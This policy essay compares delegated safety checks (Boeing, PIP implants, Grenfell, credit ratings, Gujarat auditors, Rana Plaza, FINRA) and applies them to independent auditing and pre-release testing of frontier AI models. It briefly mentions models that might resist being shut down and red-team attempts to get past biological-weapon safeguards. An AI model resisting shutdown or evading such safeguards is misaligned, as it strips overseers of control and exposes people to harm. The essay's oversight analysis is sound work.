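In 2019, after the crashes, the FAA took back from Boeing the final check on each finished 737 MAX, which ends with an airworthiness certificate. In 2022 it did the same for the larger 787 because of production problems. The agency renewed Boeing's overall authorisation for three years in May 2025. From 29 September 2025 the FAA (2025) let Boeing issue some of the certificates again, on alternating weeks. The FAA (2026) reports that its own weeks and Boeing's produced comparable findings, so since 20 July 2026 Boeing has again issued the certificates for all new aircraft of both types.

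The other task is approving a design, the stage at which MCAS's flaws went undetected. The FAA has kept tighter control of this task. Before it approved the MAX-7, a smaller version of the aircraft, in August 2026, the FAA performed or directly reviewed significant work on flight controls, pilot responses, and other new or safety-critical features. This seems a sensible way to divide the work, although the review took almost a decade. The FAA's supervision still has gaps. The DOT Office of Inspector General (2024), which audits the US Department of Transportation, made 16 recommendations on the FAA's oversight of Boeing's production and found that the FAA still struggled to deal with allegations of undue pressure within Boeing.

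### The certifier that PIP chose

Boeing's representatives were its own employees, but outside checkers can fail too. The European Union used them for breast implants, and they did not prevent a fraud that harmed thousands of women.

Under a 1993 directive, EU member states had to ensure that only medical devices meeting its requirements reached the market. They left much of the checking to "notified bodies", usually private companies, and manufacturers could choose which one to apply to. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) chose TÜV Rheinland, a German certifier, which worked for PIP under a private contract.

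TÜV Rheinland's job was to assess PIP's design documents and quality control system. Between 1998 and 2008 it visited the company eight times and announced every visit in advance. It never inspected PIP's business records or ordered an inspection of the implants. In 2010 the French authorities established that PIP had been using industrial silicone that did not meet quality standards.

Elisabeth Schmitt received PIP implants in Germany in December 2008 and had them removed in 2012. By then PIP was insolvent, so she sued its certifier, TÜV Rheinland, for €40,000. She argued that the certifier could have discovered the fraud by looking at delivery notes and invoices. A German appeal court rejected her claim, partly because it thought the certifier's work was not meant to protect patients.

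The case then reached the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice. In *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber) of 16 February 2017* (2017), the judges disagreed with the German court and said the purpose of certification was to protect the people who use the devices. But they held that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced visits, examine devices or read business records, although the directive allowed it to do so. It had to take all necessary steps only when there was evidence that a device might not meet the requirements. Whether a careless certifier owed patients compensation depended on national law.

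A certifier has no duty to examine a manufacturer's invoices or implants until it has evidence of fraud, but it is unlikely to find that evidence without examining them. Under the International Court of Justice's climate opinion, by contrast, states are expected to seek out the information they need to assess a risk. A state can therefore fall short of its own duty if it relies on a checker that has no duty to seek out such information.

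The Court of Justice had a reason to leave certifiers some discretion, since the directive required these "notified bodies" to be independent and scientifically competent. Certifiers would also be slow and expensive if they treated every client with suspicion. Medtech Insight's *EU Court Ruling Throws Confusion On Need For Notified Body Unannounced Inspections* reported that the judgment raised more questions than it answered. The EU settled the question of unannounced inspections in April 2017 with a new regulation on medical devices, which requires an unannounced audit at least once every five years, though manufacturers still choose and pay their certifiers.

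### Fire tests before Grenfell

On 14 June 2017 a kitchen fire at Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in London, spread up the outside of the building and killed 72 people. A recent refurbishment had covered the tower in aluminium panels with a core of polyethylene, a plastic that burns fiercely. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry's final report, published in September 2024, blamed decades of failure by central government and the construction industry.

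The British government was responsible for the building regulations and the official guidance on complying with them. It ran its own fire research laboratory, the Building Research Establishment, until privatising it in 1997. Manufacturers then paid the laboratory to test their products. They also paid the British Board of Agrément, a private certifier, for certificates that architects and building inspectors trusted.

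Some manufacturers took advantage of this. Arconic, which made the panels, had test results from the mid-2000s showing that they burned much worse when folded into boxes, as they later were at Grenfell, than when riveted flat. It kept these results from the certifier, which issued a reassuring certificate in 2008. Celotex, which made most of the insulation, added fire-resistant boards to the wall it had tested in 2014, and the laboratory's report did not mention them. The inquiry found "systematic dishonesty" among the manufacturers, and found that the certifier had failed to manage the conflict between keeping its customers and examining their products rigorously.

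However, in a test that the government itself commissioned in 2001, a panel of the same general type burned violently within minutes. The government did not publish the result or tighten its guidance. According to the inquiry, the government had also narrowed the advice it sought from the privatised laboratory and left one relatively junior official in charge of the fire guidance. A public laboratory would have made it harder for manufacturers to carry out some of their tricks, but it would not have made ministers act on what they already knew.

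Parliament has since returned some of these checks to the state. Under the Building Safety Act 2022, a public regulator checks the plans for high-rise blocks of flats against the regulations, and developers can no longer choose who does it. The inquiry recommended going further and making a single construction regulator responsible for testing and certifying products as well.

### Credit ratings that regulators relied on

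American financial regulators relied on private companies they did not employ to judge risk. A credit rating is a private company's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay. From 1975, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) used ratings to set how much capital stockbrokers had to hold against losses. Under a 2001 rule, a high rating let banks hold only $1.60 of capital for every $100 of mortgage securities, compared with $8 for every $100 of ordinary business loans.

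The bank that created a security chose the rating agency and paid its fee. If one agency was too strict, the bank could go to another. The US Congress set up the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission to investigate the 2008 crash. The commission reported in 2011 that Moody's, one of the three main agencies, had given its top rating to nearly 45,000 mortgage-related securities between 2000 and 2007. Of those that received it in 2006, 83% were later downgraded.

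Better information was available. Clayton Holdings, which banks hired to check samples of the mortgages they were buying, found that 28% of the loans it examined between January 2006 and June 2007 failed to meet the required standards. The banks accepted 39% of the failing loans anyway. A former president of Clayton told the Commission that the firm had offered its findings to the rating agencies, but none had used them. Regulators knew even less about the underlying loans because they saw only the finished rating.

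Many things caused the crisis, and four of the ten commissioners dissented from the report. Three of the dissenters put more weight on a worldwide credit bubble, but they also counted credit rating failures among the essential causes. Millions of people lost jobs or homes, and most of them had never bought a mortgage security.

Throughout, the credit rating agencies bore little responsibility for their ratings. A 2006 law let the SEC supervise the agencies but barred it from regulating how they determined ratings. In 2010 Congress ordered regulators to remove ratings from their rules and created an office within the SEC to examine the agencies, but issuers still pay for most ratings.

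### How delegation fails

Four mechanisms recur in these cases, though not with equal force.

| Mechanism | Boeing 737 MAX | PIP implants | Grenfell Tower | Credit ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The checked party pays | Boeing employed the representatives | PIP hired its certifier | Manufacturers bought tests and certificates | Banks bought ratings |
| The state lacks expertise | About 24 engineers oversaw 1,500 representatives | States left routine assessment to certifiers | The government sold its laboratory | Regulators did not assess the securities |
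| Information stays inside the firm | Managers stood between representatives and the FAA | The certifier reported to PIP | Manufacturers withheld test results | Banks held the data on bad loans |
| Nobody takes responsibility | The FAA and Boeing each relied on the other | The certifier had no general duty to look | Builders, inspectors and officials relied on certificates | The SEC could not regulate the agencies' methods |

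Payment can influence a checker without anyone offering a bribe. A rating agency or certifier that finds too many faults may lose the client to a more lenient competitor. Boeing's representatives could not lose their client this way, but finding too many faults could damage their careers. The evidence of such influence is weakest for PIP, because the Schmitt judgment does not establish that money influenced TÜV Rheinland. The certifier may only have done what it thought the rules required.

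A regulator that stops doing a task loses the people who know how to do it, and then has more reason to delegate. An international panel of aviation authorities warned that the FAA's engineers may have lacked the technical insight to judge the 737 MAX because they had not been involved enough in the work. One FAA employee said in a survey that meetings with Boeing were like "showing up to a knife fight with Nerf weapons", which are foam toys. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure also cites a warning that the FAA's unions gave in February 2017, a month before the agency approved the MAX. The unions argued that after-the-fact audits were unlikely to find unsafe features, and that a company under financial pressure could not be trusted to judge itself correctly every time.

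Whether the state learns of a worry inside a firm depends on who must report to whom. Under the 1993 directive, TÜV Rheinland sent its assessment reports to PIP. It had to inform the authorities if it suspended, withdrew or restricted a certificate, or if they might need to step in. The state might therefore hear nothing while the certifier was satisfied, and it could not tell whether the certifier had checked carefully or hardly at all.

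Divided responsibility makes the other problems harder to notice because each party has some reason to believe that another has checked. An architect could trust a panel because it had a certificate, while the certifier trusted the manufacturer's data and officials trusted the whole arrangement. Similarly, the FAA could assume that Boeing would point out a new and dangerous feature, while Boeing could assume that anything the FAA had approved was safe.

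### What the inquiries cannot show

These cases show how delegation can fail, but not how often it does, because governments set up inquiries only after disasters. If firms carried out 1,000 checks for the state and 5 went badly wrong, while officials carried out 100 and 2 went badly wrong, inquiries would describe more failures by firms, even though the officials' checks failed at four times the rate.

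It is hard to say how much delegated certification contributed to the safety of American airlines, because better pilot training, maintenance and air traffic control also help keep passengers alive. The airlines had only one passenger death from 2010 to 2018, when delegation was widespread. In 2018, four American manufacturers approved about 94% of the certification activities for their own aircraft. Dan Elwell, then the acting head of the FAA, repeated the safety record to foreign aviation officials in May 2019, after both 737 MAX crashes. But the record covers only American airlines, so it excludes both crashes.

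Checks by officials fail too. In January 2024 a panel flew off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in midair. The FAA had taken full control of 737 MAX approvals in 2019 (Funk, 2026, *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy*), so it had issued the certificate for this nearly new aircraft itself. Boeing's power to certify its own jets therefore can't explain why the final check missed the fault. The FAA then limited production to 38 of the jets a month, and had raised the limit to 47 by the summer of 2026. Limiting production may well have improved safety more than changing who issued the certificates.

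The alternating weeks at Boeing are the closest thing here to an experiment, and they support the same conclusion. Over eight months, the findings of Boeing's inspectors and the government's were comparable. They should have differed if Boeing's inspectors had been much more lenient. However, Boeing knew that the FAA was comparing the results and would use them to decide whether to return Boeing's powers, so its staff had a strong reason to be careful. The comparison also covered a routine check at the end of production, so it provides little evidence about whether Boeing would report a worrying test of a new design.

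A better-known failure of state-run checks is the Deepwater Horizon disaster. The drilling rig was working for the oil company BP in the Gulf of Mexico when it exploded on 20 April 2010. Eleven workers died, and oil flowed into the sea for 87 days. The Minerals Management Service, a federal agency, had approved the drilling plans and inspected the rig with its own staff. The presidential commission that investigated the disaster reported in 2011 that the agency had lacked the money, training and technical knowledge to keep up with drilling in deep water. Its rules did not require the pressure test that the crew misread shortly before the explosion.

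The agency also collected billions of dollars a year in revenue from the companies it regulated. No oil company paid the agency's inspectors directly, but the government had a strong financial interest in more drilling, and the commission concluded that this interest had taken priority over safety. After the disaster, the Interior Department split the agency to separate safety oversight from revenue collection. The case isn't fully comparable to the others, because the agency had taken many of its technical standards from the oil industry's trade association. It still shows that a publicly funded regulator can have a conflict of interest and know too little.

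Staff shortages can weaken public checks even at a well-established regulator. Behm (2026) told Congress in *Oversight of Department of Transportation Programs and Activities* that a third of the inspector posts were vacant at the FAA office that oversees United Airlines. The agency sometimes inspected by video when it would normally have to send an inspector.

Officials don't always check better than firms, because conflicts of interest and ignorance can ruin either kind of check. But when a state delegates checks, it also depends on someone else to tell it about a problem and may be unsure who has to act. The inquiries' evidence is strongest on these points, since emails and test reports can show who knew about a danger and whom they told, even if they can't show how often dangers go unreported.

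### How far this applies to AI developers

The conflict of interest that arises when a firm pays its own checker would be almost the same in AI. Developers would choose and pay their own checkers under both the White House accord and the FRONTIER Act. There are only a few frontier developers, so an auditor that specialises in them could lose much of its income by upsetting one. The auditor would also have more room to be lenient than an aircraft inspector, because aviation has detailed rules on how an aircraft must perform, while there is no agreement on how safe a frontier model must be or how to measure it. An auditor that approved a weak safeguard could often defend the decision as a reasonable difference of opinion.

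The loss of state expertise applies less directly to AI, because most governments have never had much expertise in frontier models. In one way this puts them in a worse position than the FAA. When the FAA took back the final checks on the 737 MAX in 2019, it already employed people who knew how to do them. A government that wanted to take over testing from AI developers would first have to find most of the people it needed, although AISI and CAISI give Britain and the United States a start. Governments do have experts on biological and nuclear weapons. But if developers did all the testing for these dangers, officials could gradually lose touch with what the models can do, as the FAA's engineers lost touch with Boeing's designs.

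Reporting lines are probably a bigger problem in AI than they were at Boeing. Boeing's representatives had a formal duty to the FAA, yet some kept important facts from it. Most people who test models for a developer have no duty to a regulator. The accord's reports to a board committee would not help if the board ignored a warning. The reported dismissal of safety warnings at OpenAI resembles what happened at Boeing in 2016, but the evidence for it is much weaker. It comes from a newspaper report, while the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure had roughly 600,000 pages of documents for its Boeing investigation.

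Californian and European law already provide ways for some information to reach people outside the company, but incident reports usually arrive after something has gone wrong. Boeing's simulator test took place six years before the first crash, when the company could still have changed the design cheaply. The equivalent for a frontier model would be a worrying test result that the developer gets before release and does not have to share.

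Responsibility is clearer in some countries than in others. The European Commission can order a developer to withdraw a dangerous model, so people know whom to blame if it does nothing. In Britain, AISI cannot stop a release, so ministers can say the decision was the developer's. Responsibility becomes less clear when other organisations deploy the model. A hospital that buys a product built on a frontier model may treat the developer's audit as proof of safety, much as architects treated the certificate for the Grenfell panels, even if the auditor never considered how a hospital would use the model.

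A mistaken approval is also harder to reverse for an open-weight AI model than for an aircraft. The FAA grounded the 737 MAX three days after the second crash, and the aircraft did not carry passengers again in the United States until Boeing had changed the software and the FAA had approved new pilot training. A developer can similarly withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but nobody can withdraw an open-weight model once others have copies.

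## When delegated checks have worked

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat compared two ways of organising private checks, which inquiries can't do. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues changed who chose, paid and supervised the pollution auditors at some factories and left the old system in place at others (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

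In 1995 farmers in Gujarat went to court because the state had not stopped factories from dumping waste into an irrigation canal. The court ordered highly polluting plants to have a yearly audit, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019). Each plant hired and paid a private auditor, who measured its pollution three times a year and reported to the plant and to the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

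Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose their certification for a false report. Despite these safeguards, a plant could still choose the most lenient auditor. Plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost roughly 40,000. With fees that low, some auditors were probably inventing readings.

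The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. The researchers chose 233 of them at random for a reformed system in 2009 and 2010, which differed from the old one in four ways:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- The auditor received a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool, whatever the report said.
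- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Towards the end, the colleges also re-checked some plants under the old system without warning the auditors. Those auditors had reported 7% of readings for airborne particles as above the legal limit, but the re-checks found 59% above it. The auditors had reported 73% of readings as just below the limit, compared with 19% in the re-checks. Across all pollutants, they had falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit.

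The reform reduced these false reports by about 80%. Firms that worked under both systems at once reported more pollution at the plants where the new rules applied, so the drop was not due to better auditors joining the reformed system. Some false reporting continued, and auditors still reported suspiciously many readings just below the limit.

Average pollution fell by 0.21 standard deviations, a unit based on how much readings vary. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and the effect on air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The dirtiest plants made nearly all the reductions, so the share of readings within the limit hardly changed.

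The way the regulator punished violations probably explains this. It threatened to close a plant or had the plant's power cut off in over 70% of cases when a reading was more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% when a reading was less than one and a half times the limit. An honest report was therefore a serious threat only to the worst polluters, and better audits reduced pollution mainly where the state was willing to punish it.

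The experiment can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because every plant in the reformed group got all four. The bonuses may have helped, since auditors in that group reported sharply higher pollution as soon as the bonuses began, but something else could have changed at the same time. Duflo and colleagues also argue that the changes depend on each other. Without random assignment, for example, a plant could still look for a lenient auditor even if the fee came from a central pool. This is plausible, but it is economic reasoning rather than a result of the experiment. A government that adopts only some of the changes therefore can't assume it will get a proportional share of the benefit.

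Gujarat adopted about half of the reforms the study tested. J-PAL announced in *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution* that new guidelines would require both random assignment of auditors and double-checking of their work. The regulator introduced random assignment and fixed fees in January 2015, but 3ie, which had funded the study, reported that by 2019 the regulator still had nobody re-checking the auditors' work on site.

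*Other important issues*, a chapter of the Comptroller and Auditor General of India's 2022 report on air pollution in Gujarat, later examined the audit reports of 26 industrial units. Only six estimated the unit's total emissions, and five of those estimates were wrong. The regulator had not asked the auditors for the missing data, and the public could not see the reports. In 2018 the state had also abolished 223 of the regulator's 728 posts, although the number of permits the regulator had granted more than tripled between 2008 and 2020. The chapter did not measure whether auditors were still lying, so it doesn't show that the reform failed. But even honest reports are of little use to a regulator that doesn't follow up when they are incomplete.

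India has since extended part of the reform to the whole country. In August 2025, the Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued rules that require auditors to be assigned to projects at random and allow later guidelines to set the auditors' fees. If an auditor and a government official disagree, the official's report prevails. The ministry states that the audits supplement government inspections and do not replace them.

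### Factory inspections after Rana Plaza

Rana Plaza was an eight-storey building near Dhaka, Bangladesh, that housed several garment factories. It collapsed on 24 April 2013 and killed 1,138 garment workers, according to the trade publication Just Style. Cracks had appeared the day before, but managers ordered the workers back inside.

Western clothing brands had relied for years on private audits of their suppliers. TÜV Rheinland, the certifier in the breast implant case, had audited one of the factories in Rana Plaza less than a year before the collapse. These audits mainly covered working conditions such as hours, wages and child labour, and the auditors were rarely structural engineers, so a factory could pass even if its building was in danger of falling down.

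Within weeks, brands and two international union federations signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh. Unlike the earlier audits, the Accord was a binding contract, so the unions could take a brand to arbitration if it broke its promises. They brought two cases, and one brand settled for $2.3 million. The Accord also had its own engineers, who inspected the factories and published their findings and the repairs each factory had to make. Brands funded the Accord according to how much they bought from Bangladesh, so the engineers did not lose income when they found faults.

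The signatories also had to stop buying from any factory that refused to make repairs, and to help ensure that their suppliers could afford the work. Including that help was sensible, because a threat alone might have closed factories that were willing to make repairs but could not pay for them.

By 2018, factories in the Bangladesh Accord had fixed about 84% of their problems, and the Accord had cut off 96 suppliers, according to the development news site Devex. Factories in the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety, a parallel scheme with mainly North American brands, had fixed 90%, and the Alliance had cut off 168 suppliers. The government ran its own programme for factories outside both schemes. Of the 754 factories still in that programme, only 14% had fixed more than half of their problems. Five years later, average progress under the state inspectorate was still only 54%, according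 to a Bangladeshi think tank's study reported in The Daily Star's *10 years after Rana Plaza disaster*. Progress was slowest on fire safety.

This comparison is less reliable than the Gujarat experiment because nobody assigned the factories at random. Factories in the government programme had no large foreign brands to help pay for repairs, so they might have made slow progress under any inspector. The comparison also doesn't show that private inspectors are better than public ones, because the private schemes could threaten factories with the loss of many large customers at once and the state inspectorate could not. The Alliance's similar results make it hard to say how much the Bangladesh Accord's binding contract contributed.

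The Bangladesh Accord had a five-year term, and in 2018 the government and factory owners wanted it to leave. They argued that safety inspection was a job for Bangladesh, not for foreign companies and unions. The unions replied that the state inspectorate was not ready, and the repair figures supported them. Bangladesh did have a duty to protect all of its garment workers, including those whose factories did not supply the signatories. But taking over working inspections before it could do them equally well would have been a poor way to meet that duty.

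After a dispute in the Bangladeshi courts, the work went to a new private body, the RMG Sustainability Council, on which factory owners sit with brands and unions. It inherited the Bangladesh Accord's staff and operations on 1 June 2020, according to The Financial Express' *Multinational renovation push after Rana plaza tragedy*. The Daily Star notes that, unlike the Bangladesh Accord, the council cannot legally force brands to stop buying from a factory that makes no progress. Brands that have signed a successor agreement still owe the unions a duty to stop buying from such a factory, so the inspectors' strongest threat now depends on a contract outside their own organisation.

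The RMG Sustainability Council (2026) reports that its inspectors had recorded 156,325 problems at 1,773 factories by 30 June 2026 and verified repairs for 81% of them. The share rises to 88% if it includes repairs that factories have reported but inspectors have not yet confirmed. Nearly 30,000 known problems were still without confirmed repairs 13 years after the collapse. The 81% is not directly comparable with the 84% from 2018, because inspectors have since found many new problems and in 2026 the International Accord, the successor agreement, changed how it calculates progress.

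### FINRA, a private regulator with a public supervisor

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the model for Demis Hassabis's proposed AI standards body, is a private non-profit organisation with much more power than an auditor. Nearly every firm that sells securities to the public has to join it. FINRA writes rules for more than 3,000 American brokerage firms, inspects the firms, and can fine them or expel them from the industry.

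The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervises FINRA under the Securities Exchange Act. FINRA must submit proposed rule changes to the SEC, which publishes them for comment. They usually need SEC approval before they take effect. Some changes, such as new fees, take effect at once, but the SEC can suspend them within 60 days. The SEC can also change or delete an existing FINRA rule on its own initiative.

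A broker penalised by FINRA can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC, and finally to a federal court. The SEC assesses the evidence itself and can cancel or reduce the penalty, but not increase it. It can also review a penalty when nobody has appealed.

Many cases never reach the SEC on appeal. Most of FINRA's disciplinary cases end in settlements, in which the broker gives up the right to appeal, and if FINRA decides not to bring a case, there is no penalty to review. Appeals therefore protect brokers from a harsh regulator better than they protect investors from a lenient one. To deal with leniency, the SEC has to inspect FINRA or investigate the brokers directly.

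FINRA's record is mixed. Its worst known failure concerns Allen Stanford, whose fraud cost investors about $7 billion and collapsed in 2009. A special committee of FINRA's board found that year that at least five sources had warned the organisation between 2003 and 2005. FINRA did not pursue these warnings properly, partly because its staff doubted that it had authority over the investments. State supervision is of little use if the supervisor also ignores the warnings, and the SEC, which supervises FINRA, did no better. The SEC's inspector general reported in 2010 that its Fort Worth office had suspected a fraud since 1997.

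FINRA also lets many people with a record of misconduct keep working. In *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (2019), the economists Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru found that about 7% of American financial advisers had such a record. About half of advisers lost their jobs after misconduct, but 44% of those found another job in the industry within a year. The economists could study this only because FINRA publishes brokers' disciplinary histories, which customers can also check before handing over money. Few private auditors disclose anything comparable.

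It is hard to say whether a government agency would have done better than FINRA, because the United States has no similar group of brokers that only the government supervises. FINRA is therefore better evidence that a state can keep legal control over a private regulator than that delegating regulation makes people safer.

### Where American law draws the line

American law has two main limits on giving public work to private bodies. One concerns contractors. A 2011 policy letter from the White House's Office of Federal Procurement Policy, *Performance of Inherently Governmental and Critical Functions*, reserves for federal employees any function "so intimately related to the public interest" that the government must perform it itself. These functions include commanding troops and deciding an agency's policy.

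Under the policy, a contractor may gather information, develop options and make recommendations, as long as officials make the decisions and can overrule the contractor. The contractor's work must not be so extensive, or so close to a finished decision, that officials have no real choice left. Agencies also need enough of their own staff to stay in control of critical work. For AI, a contractor could test a model for the government and recommend blocking it, but an official would have to make the decision and understand the test well enough to disagree.

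The Constitution sets the other limit. The private nondelegation doctrine restricts how far private actors can exercise the powers of Congress, as the Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. Consumers’ Research* explains. In 1936 the Supreme Court struck down a law that let a majority of coal producers and miners set hours and wages for the rest. In 1940 it upheld a law that let coal producers propose prices, which a public commission could approve, change or reject.

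The Supreme Court applied the same distinction in 2025, when it upheld a fund that subsidises services for rural areas, people on low incomes, schools, libraries and rural hospitals. Telecommunications companies have to pay into the fund. A private non-profit company estimates how much the fund needs, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) sets the contributions. A federal appeals court had called this a "double-layered delegation" and found it unconstitutional because Congress had passed its power to the FCC, which had passed it on to the company (quoted in Perry, Tripp and colleagues, 2025, *Supreme Court Upholds FCC Universal Service Fund Against Nondelegation Challenge*).

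The Supreme Court reversed that decision by six votes to three. According to SCOTUSblog's *Federal Communications Commission v. Consumers’ Research*, the Court held that the FCC had kept all decision-making authority and relied on the company "only for non-binding advice". The FCC also appoints the company's board and approves its budget, according to the legal website Oyez.

The ruling requires fairly little public control. Under the FCC's rules, the company's projections take effect if the FCC does nothing for 14 days. An agency can keep the legal power to decide without using it often. Approval by default may be acceptable for a telephone fund, where the FCC can correct a mistake in the next quarter, but it would be a bad rule for open-weight models.

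The law is less settled when a private body enforces rules itself. In November 2024 a federal appeals court in Washington ruled that FINRA probably could not expel a brokerage firm before the SEC could review the decision, because the firm might go out of business before the review. Appeals courts have also disagreed about a private authority that enforces horse racing safety rules under the Federal Trade Commission. The casebook supplement *Summer 2024 Fourth Edition Update Memo* (2024) includes the objection that a case may never reach the commission, for example because the parties settle.

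A law that let a private verifier block an AI model on its own authority would therefore invite a legal challenge. But neither limit applies to the auditors in the White House accord, because they have no public power. American law thus restricts a government more when it gives private bodies too much power than when it leaves them to check each other. The state's duty to protect demands more, since it requires adequate oversight of delegated services as well as the right to decide.

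### Six conditions for delegated checks

These cases support six conditions, some much more strongly than others. Only the Gujarat evidence is experimental, and that experiment tested several of the conditions together.

| Condition | Main evidence | External auditor in the White House accord |
|---|---|---|
| The checked company neither chooses the checker nor controls its pay | Gujarat's random assignment and central pool; the Bangladesh Accord's funding | Not met: the developer hires the auditor |
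| The checker measures against a clear standard | Legal pollution limits in Gujarat | Not met: each developer sets its own minimum standards |
| Someone else repeats part of the work | Gujarat's unannounced re-checks | Not met: the accord provides no re-checks |
| Findings reach the state and, where safe, the public | The Bangladesh Accord's published inspections; FINRA's disciplinary records | Not met: the auditor's findings go to a board committee |
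| A bad finding has consequences | Gujarat's penalties; suppliers cut off in Bangladesh | Partly met: the company promises to fix problems |
| A public body can overrule the checker and knows enough to do so | The FCC ruling; the SEC's failure over Stanford | Not met: no official has this role |

Suppose an external auditor finds that a filter meant to block questions about biological weapons lets through 5% of dangerous requests. Under the White House accord, the auditor would report this to the committee of the company's board. The committee might order a repair, or it might decide that 5% is acceptable, since no outside standard sets a lower limit. The government and the public might never learn the result, and the company could hire a more lenient auditor the next year.

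If the six conditions were in place, a public body would assign the auditor from an approved list and pay it a fixed fee from a fund that all developers paid into. The auditor would send its result to the government and the developer at the same time. Other experts would repeat some of the tests, and an official would compare the 5% with a limit set before the audit began. If the filter failed, the developer would have to repair it by a set date or keep the model off the market. The public would learn that the filter had failed, but not which questions got through.

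Copying Gujarat exactly would not work, because there are far fewer AI developers than polluting plants. If an auditor in Gujarat invented ten readings, and each had an independent 20% chance of being re-checked, there was about an 89% chance that officials would re-check at least one. If officials instead picked whole reports at random at the same 20% rate, an auditor who writes one report a year on one developer would face only a 20% chance of a re-check. Re-checking part of every frontier audit would be better, and with so few audits it should cost little compared with what developers spend on training.

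Random assignment would also help less if only three or four firms were qualified to audit frontier models. Each firm would expect to deal with the same developers again, possibly as customers for its other services. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments in industries where an auditor needs a long time to learn about a client, which seems right for AI. A developer could have the same auditor for three years, for example, but not be allowed to dismiss it or buy anything else from it.

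The hardest condition to meet is a clear standard. Engineers who measure smoke from the same chimney should get roughly the same answer, and the law sets the limit. But two honest auditors may disagree about whether a model is safe. So the re-checks should begin with things that people can measure in the same way, such as whether a filter blocks a fixed set of requests or whether an outsider can steal the model's trained parameters. Where the right answer is unclear, paying auditors for agreeing with the re-check would be unwise, because it would reward them for guessing what the other experts think.

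The six signatories could meet some of these conditions without a new law. They could create a common fund, let somebody else assign the auditors, and publish summaries of the results. They could also make their promises binding by contract, as the clothing brands did. At present, the dates they agreed in December appear in a statement that the White House posted on X, as Stan reports, and nobody can take a company to arbitration over it.

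A contract would need another party with a reason to enforce it. In Bangladesh, unions represented the workers who would die if a building collapsed. No organisation represents everyone a frontier model could harm, though hospitals, banks and other deployers could sign contracts covering some of the risks. A contract also couldn't let an official stop a release by a developer that hadn't signed it, so Congress would have to grant that power by statute.

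## Who should test models before release

An official with the power to stop a release needs testing to know which models to stop. Different people can make the five decisions involved in testing a model before release: which danger to test for, how to build the test, who runs it, how to interpret the result, and whether to release the model.

### Dividing the work into decisions

Each decision may require up to four things: the developer's inside knowledge, secret government information, independence from the developer, and public authority, meaning the right to decide for everyone.

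| Decision | Inside knowledge | Secret information | Independence | Public authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which danger to test for | Useful, since developers see new abilities first | Useful | Needed | Needed |
| How to build the test | Often needed | Needed for some weapons tests | Needed if outsiders can't check the test | Not needed |
| Who runs it | Needed, at least as access to the model | Needed for some weapons tests | Needed for severe dangers | Needed only to compel access |
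| How to read the result | Useful | Sometimes needed | Needed | Not needed |
| Whether to release the model | Useful | Sometimes needed | Needed | Needed |

What a pass means depends on which danger the test covers. The US government's voluntary framework was still unpublished in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, but *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that it tests models' hacking abilities. A model could pass a hacking test and still help someone make a biological weapon.

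Official rules rarely mention testing whether people can stop or override an AI system. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) examines 136 provisions on evaluation and verification, and only four mention such tests. Three are in a framework from the Australian state of New South Wales and one is in India's guidelines. A developer in one of the other jurisdictions could follow every rule without checking whether its model resists being shut down.

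A developer that decides which dangers to test for can choose the ones that suit it. OpenAI's blueprint for a federal law covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, and AI that speeds up its own development, but not privacy, discrimination or fraud. The Institute for Security and Technology considers this focus on catastrophe defensible but convenient, because it shifts the burden from developers to the government. It would be better for the state to set a minimum list of dangers and for developers to add to it as they find new ones.

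### Four ways to develop a test

*Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, 2025), published by the University of Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, is the most useful guide to the second decision. It compares four ways of developing a test.

| Who develops the test | Main advantages | Main disadvantages |
|---|---|---|
| A government institute such as AISI | Independence, security and access to classified information | High cost; does little to help other testers develop |
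| A government institute with contracted experts | Specialist skills, with access to classified information and fairly easy oversight | High cost; effort spent on coordination |
| Outside organisations, with grants from governments or developers | Room to experiment and to repeat each other's work | Less quality control and public accountability |
| The developer | Expertise and low cost | Conflict of interest; less oversight |

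The study proposes nine criteria for choosing between them. The criteria about the danger include how rare the necessary expertise is, how much secret information the work requires, how urgently people need the test, and how important it is to prevent the harm. The criteria about the method include the level of access to the model, the cost, the technical skills, and how easily a public body could verify that the test works.

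Outside verification can make up for a developer's conflict of interest in testing its own model. An outside expert can read 500 test questions with known answers and see whether the developer made them too easy. But if the developer's staff spend a month trying to break the model's safeguards, it is much harder for an outsider to tell whether they tried their best.

Thurnherr and colleagues apply the criteria in two steps. They first ask who is capable of developing the test, which depends on skills, access, security clearance and money. They then ask which of the capable candidates is most suitable. A suitable tester can work quickly and is independent enough for the severity of the risk. If the tester's interests conflict with the public's, a public body should be able to notice when the test doesn't work.

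### Two tests for help with biological weapons

Suppose a government wants to know whether a model gives detailed instructions for making an advanced biological weapon. Skilled testers with extensive access to the model would try to get past its safeguards.

Secrecy rules out many possible testers in the first step, because the test may require classified information. Some people in private companies have security clearance, but large-scale work with classified material is difficult in the private sector and sometimes impossible. The developer has the best access to the model but may lack the classified information. A government institute has experts on biological weapons and can get access to the model if the developer grants it or the law requires it.

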